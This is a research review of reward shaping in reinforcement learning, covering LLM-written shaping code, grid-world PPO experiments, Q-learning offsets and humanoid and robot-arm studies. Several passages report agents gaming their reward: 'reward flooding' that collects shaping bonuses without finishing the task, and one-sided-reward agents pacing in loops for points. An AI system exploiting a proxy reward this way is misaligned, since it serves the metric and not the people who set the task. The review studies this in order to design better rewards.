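Wang and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model, Claude Haiku, can freely mix bonuses and penalties. In most of their grid worlds, an agent has to find keys, open doors or reach a goal.

Two failures recurred. In the first, called reward flooding, the agent accumulates shaping rewards without completing the task. In the second, the code is based on a misunderstanding of the environment, for example of what its data fields mean. Rewarding changes in a bounded potential would prevent unlimited flooding, but would not correct a potential based on misread data.

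The result could depend almost entirely on the quality of the written function. On one grid with a locked door, the standard deviation in success rate was 47.5 percentage points between different functions and 0.3 between training runs.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues train an agent briefly, check for signs of failure and ask the model to revise its code, up to three times. One check raises a warning if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. On the locked-door grid, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 97.6% after revision. On a grid with a corridor and a key, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, with large differences between runs.

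The diagnosis may explain little of the gain. Adding a fixed list of common failures to the prompt recovered much of the improvement. The researchers tested three language models on two tasks, giving the first attempt the same information as the revisions, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing four functions without revision and choosing among them was also competitive.

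Shaping lowered the success rate on a grid with a gap in a wall of lava. Agents succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without shaping, 38.2% with the model's first shaping function and 54.4% with the revised one. The checks also raised false alarms in robot running tasks, which have no success signal to compare with the reward.

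## What agents learned under difference, level and one-sided rewards

Most of the comparisons so far have used arithmetic to find the behaviour with the highest return, but an agent with limited training may never find that behaviour. Exact shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, yet some agents trained with it have learned faster than unshaped agents, others more slowly, and others not at all. A few experiments change the form of the reward and keep the rest of the training fixed or nearly fixed.

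### Four rewards on the same grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two tasks on their 9×9 grid. In one, a wall separates the agent from the goal, and in the other, a line of lava does. Each barrier has a single opening, and the layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells. It learns with PPO, using the same standard settings in every run.

One group of agents received only the task reward. Two other groups also received exact shaping, one with the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential and the other with the shortest path. A fourth group received a one-sided reward for reducing the straight-line distance. Including two smaller variants, there were 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of reward, task and view.

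The table gives the average success rate over all of training, which is high only if an agent learns both early and well. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned, meaning they ended with a success rate below 10%.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight line | Shortest path | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
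| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not run |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not run |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs. On the lava grid, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010, corrected for multiple comparisons). It also beat the task reward alone with the smaller view (p = 0.007), but the result with the larger view is borderline (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not detectably help on this grid. On the wall grid with the smaller view, it lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002), so a reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy can still slow learning.

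Shortest-path shaping probably helped because the path leads through the opening in the lava, which unshaped agents had trouble finding. In five unshaped runs on the lava grid with the larger view, fewer than 2% of the final test episodes ended in lava, while 22% ran out of time. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent never got past the lava line. With straight-line shaping, 23% of all test episodes ran out of time on the near side of the lava, compared with 6% with shortest-path shaping. On the wall grid with the larger view, unshaped agents already learned well, which left little room for shaping to help.

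Agents trained with the one-sided reward learned neither task in any of the 20 runs. After training, they walked in loops in almost every test episode. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of undiscounted shaping reward, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for exact shaping with the same distance. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells could earn only about 7 points in 324 steps, including the first approach to the goal. The agents must therefore have found longer loops, which spend a smaller share of their actions on turning. For example, pacing back and forth over four cells in line with the goal would earn between 11 and 12 points.

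Both groups used the same distance and the same learner, so comparing them gives direct evidence about the form of the reward. However, the one-sided reward leaves out both the discount factor and the penalty for losing progress. The loops suggest that the missing penalty caused the problem, but only a group rewarded with the plain, undiscounted difference could have confirmed this.

### Deaths in the lava and runs that never learned

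The remaining findings are exploratory: Khabibullaev and Dandekar report them as estimates, not as tests of a prediction they had registered. One concerns deaths in lava, which a negative potential rewards like any other ending. These are the shares of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps:

| View | Task reward only | Shortest path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
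| 7×7 | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5×5 | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

Agents that died more often did not always learn more slowly. Agents with the shortest-path potential died more often than unshaped agents but learned faster. Agents with the one-sided reward died least, in 7.7% of episodes, but never learned to reach the goal. Agents given a lower potential next to the lava ended 56.3% of early episodes in lava and learned no faster than agents with the ordinary straight-line potential.

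On the wall grid with the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned the task. The other seven ended with success rates of 94% to 100%, so the table's average of 0.65 doesn't describe any single run. With so few runs, the gap between these ten runs and the unshaped agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). With the larger view, all ten runs using the same potential learned the task.

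The small reward that exact shaping gives for standing still does not fully explain these failures. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turns this reward into a penalty, two of ten new runs never learned. At 500,000 steps, five of the ten were succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three before the change.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested only two small grids and one configuration of PPO, which they did not tune for each reward. The VecNormalize wrapper also rescaled the shaping rewards during training. The shortest path contains information about the map that the agent cannot see. No run supplied that information in another way, such as by giving the distance as an input to the part of PPO that predicts returns, so the benefit may come from the extra information as much as from the shaping. The researchers also tested whether shaping helps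 more when the agent sees less, and found no detectable effect.

### How equal best policies can be unequally easy to learn

The invariance theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't cover how an agent learns it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee any learning speed, and that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to solve. There are established theoretical answers to the first question but only limited ones to the second.

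PPO shows how the potential affects learning. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, and credits each action according to the critic's prediction errors over the following steps. An error's weight shrinks by a factor of γλ with each step, where λ is a setting that shortens the horizon. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so an error 50 steps later has less than 5% of its full weight.

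Suppose the critic still predicts zero everywhere and the agent has not yet received any task reward. Under exact shaping, the credit for an action in state s₀ is then:

```
γ(1 − λ) × [Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]  −  Φ(s₀)
```

The last term is the same for every action in s₀. The rest is a weighted sum of later potentials, with about 95% of the weight on the next 50 steps. An untrained agent therefore learns to reach high-potential states soon, even if the route to the goal leads away from them. If Φ is a negative distance, the zero potential at the end of an episode is the highest, which fits the early deaths in the lava.

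With exact shaping, this influence fades as the critic improves. Once the critic predicts the unshaped value minus the potential, V − Φ, the potentials cancel, and PPO gives each action the same credit as it would without shaping. Until then, a good potential leads the agent to the goal, while a bad one teaches it habits that it later has to unlearn. *EvIL* (2024) describes the benefit of shaping as a shorter effective planning horizon, since the agent can judge a move by what happens soon afterwards.

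An agent with a limited view may never learn the potential Φ accurately. Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, but the same 5×5 patch can appear at different distances from the goal, and the critic has to make the same prediction each time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest this and the rescaling of rewards as possible causes of the three failed runs, but they tested neither explanation.

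### A constant that decides whether an agent learns

In Q-learning, the initial value estimates determine how an agent responds to its first rewards. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a square grid with a potential that pointed correctly to the goal from every cell. They used γ = 0.95 and started all estimates at −1, 0 or 1. They also shifted the potential, which added a constant b to the shaping reward of every ordinary step.

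When the task gave a reward only at the goal, the right b according to the theory was −0.05, 0 or 0.05 points per step, depending on the initial estimates. With the matching b, agents quickly learned the best policy. With a different b, their performance did not improve within 250,000 steps, although the best policy was the same.

In a second version, every step gave −1, and b had to be about 1. At γ = 0.95, that means lowering the potential by 20, which adds 20 to the last reward of every episode. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when the time limit ended an episode, so the agent received the extra 20 then too. Some runs learned quickly, while others got stuck moving back and forth into a cell where the time limit had ended an earlier episode.

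Two further tasks used DQN, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets 1 point per step until it fails. With b at or below zero, agents learned faster than without shaping and reached a better policy, but with b above zero their performance stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, and the agent gets −1 point per step. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1 gave the best ones.

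The theory predicts these opposite signs, because b has to offset a reward of +1 per step in Cart Pole and −1 in Mountain Car. The last step may add to the effect, because at γ = 0.99, setting b to 1 adds 100 to the reward for ending an episode. Apart from the time limit, an episode of Mountain Car ends only at the top of the hill, while an episode of Cart Pole ends in failure.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the reward by only 0.01 per ordinary step, and their PPO agents still failed. A constant shift may matter less to PPO, which does not choose actions by comparing stored estimates for tried and untried ones. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

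### A humanoid's posture as a level and as a change

None of these experiments included a level reward. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared one with a progress difference in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run and turn at commanded speeds. Three added terms rewarded an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and symmetrical leg joints. They did ten training runs with these terms as level rewards, ten with them as differences, and ten without them.

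All three groups learned to run within 1,000 rounds of training, which took about half an hour. The researchers judged them by the rewards that all groups shared. The difference group did slightly better and learned slightly faster, but its larger advantage was consistency. The variance between runs was 0.946 with difference rewards, 1.905 with level rewards and 2.025 without the added terms.

Robots trained without the added reward terms tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both forms of the added reward corrected the leg position, but robots trained with the level reward stayed closer to the specified posture. Their body height averaged 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres for robots trained with the difference reward.

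The researchers also varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large weights on the level rewards, the agents improved their posture at the expense of running performance. The upright term did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway. The difference terms worked across a much wider range of weights.

The difference terms may have been this robust partly because they were weak. Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor γ out of these terms but trained with γ = 0.99. For a robot that never falls, a difference reward without γ ranks policies the same way as a level reward with a hundredth of its weight. The tuned weight of the height term was 2 as a level reward and 1 as a difference, so its long-run effect was 200 times smaller as a difference. Even at ten times its tuned weight, the height difference corresponds to a level reward with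 a weight of 0.1, while the weakest level reward they tried had a weight of 0.2. The comparison therefore does not show whether a very small level reward would have been just as robust.

Jeon and colleagues deliberately left out γ. They found that including it could make learning unstable, and that training converged faster and more stably without it, though they give no figures. Tan and colleagues reported the opposite for their robots, which succeeded far more often with policy-invariant shaping. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since a robot that has to finish a job can stall just before the end, whereas a humanoid that has to keep running has no final step to avoid.

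### Learned scores as levels and as changes

Later studies compare the two forms using scores that a network learns from preferences. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label which of two successive states is closer to completing the task, then trains a network on these labels to score each state. The agent's reward is either the score itself or the change in the score. The paper tests both rewards on three grid worlds and three simulated robots, with five runs per method.

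When strong language models ranked the states, agents on the grids learned faster and reached higher returns with the difference reward than with the level reward. With the two weaker models, neither reward worked on the grids with locked doors. The difference reward's advantage was smaller on the robot tasks, and the level reward did better on Hopper with the weaker models. Lin and colleagues attribute the Hopper result to their prompt, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed in successive states.

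They also explain why difference rewards should be robust to uncertain judgments. If a model can't tell which of two neighbouring states is better, its answers vary, and the network learns to give both states the same score. The difference between them is then zero, so the agent gets no misleading signal. Under a level reward, it would still receive the full score.

Preferences also do not set a zero point for the score, because adding a constant to every state's score does not change which state ranks higher. As in the corridor, the constant changes a level reward but not a difference. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the level reward to an average of zero and adding a penalty per step.

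In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare a four-legged robot's recorded movements separately for speed, stability and smoothness. They trained agents on four simulated terrains, with five runs for each method. Agents rewarded with the score itself, instead of the difference in score, learned more slowly and had worse final performance on every terrain.

Chen and colleagues made the same switch to difference rewards in two competing methods, one based on reward code written by a language model and the other on a single overall preference. With this change, training often became unstable or plateaued early. They suspect that the original rewards were poorly structured, but they did not test this.

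*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests exact shaping more closely. A small model compares pairs of camera images, and a score learned from these comparisons is added to a simulated robot arm's task reward, either as a level reward or through exact shaping. On two of the five tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, the two forms gave similar improvements. On the other three, pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, the level reward interfered with learning a good policy, while exact shaping still helped. Each result comes from five runs.

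On two other tasks, opening a door and opening a drawer, the model's labels were no better than chance. Exact shaping still did slightly better than the task reward alone, while the level reward could do worse. In a separate test on the door task, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave the correct label a fixed share of the time, and ran each setting 20 times. Labels that were at least 60% correct sped up learning. When every label was wrong, agents learned more slowly at first but eventually learned the task, which is consistent with the theorem.

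The outcome can also depend on the learning algorithm. *ABPT* (2025) replaced a reward for distance with one for approach speed in a simulated race through gates. Agents trained with two algorithms then passed more gates per episode, but a third algorithm failed. It learns by calculating, through the simulator, how the agent's actions affect the reward.

### Few like-for-like comparisons

Across the studies, a guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy did not ensure that the potential helped agents learn. The straight-line distance, a mismatched constant and inaccurate labels all slowed agents down, even with exact shaping. In most of the comparisons, changes in a score were a more forgiving reward than the score itself. The exceptions were Hopper and the two competing methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

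However, few of the experiments compare a level reward with a difference reward under otherwise identical conditions. Jeon and colleagues weighted the two forms differently, and Lin and colleagues rescaled only the level reward. In the robot-arm study, only the version with exact shaping compressed the score to between 0 and 0.9.

Chen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the reward's form, because they changed the form and left the other settings alone. The score was their entire reward, so its weight could not favour one kind of behaviour over another. Switching from level to difference improved learning with one score and often disrupted it with two others. A change in the best policy alone does not easily explain these results, because both forms rank policies in the same order for a robot that never falls.
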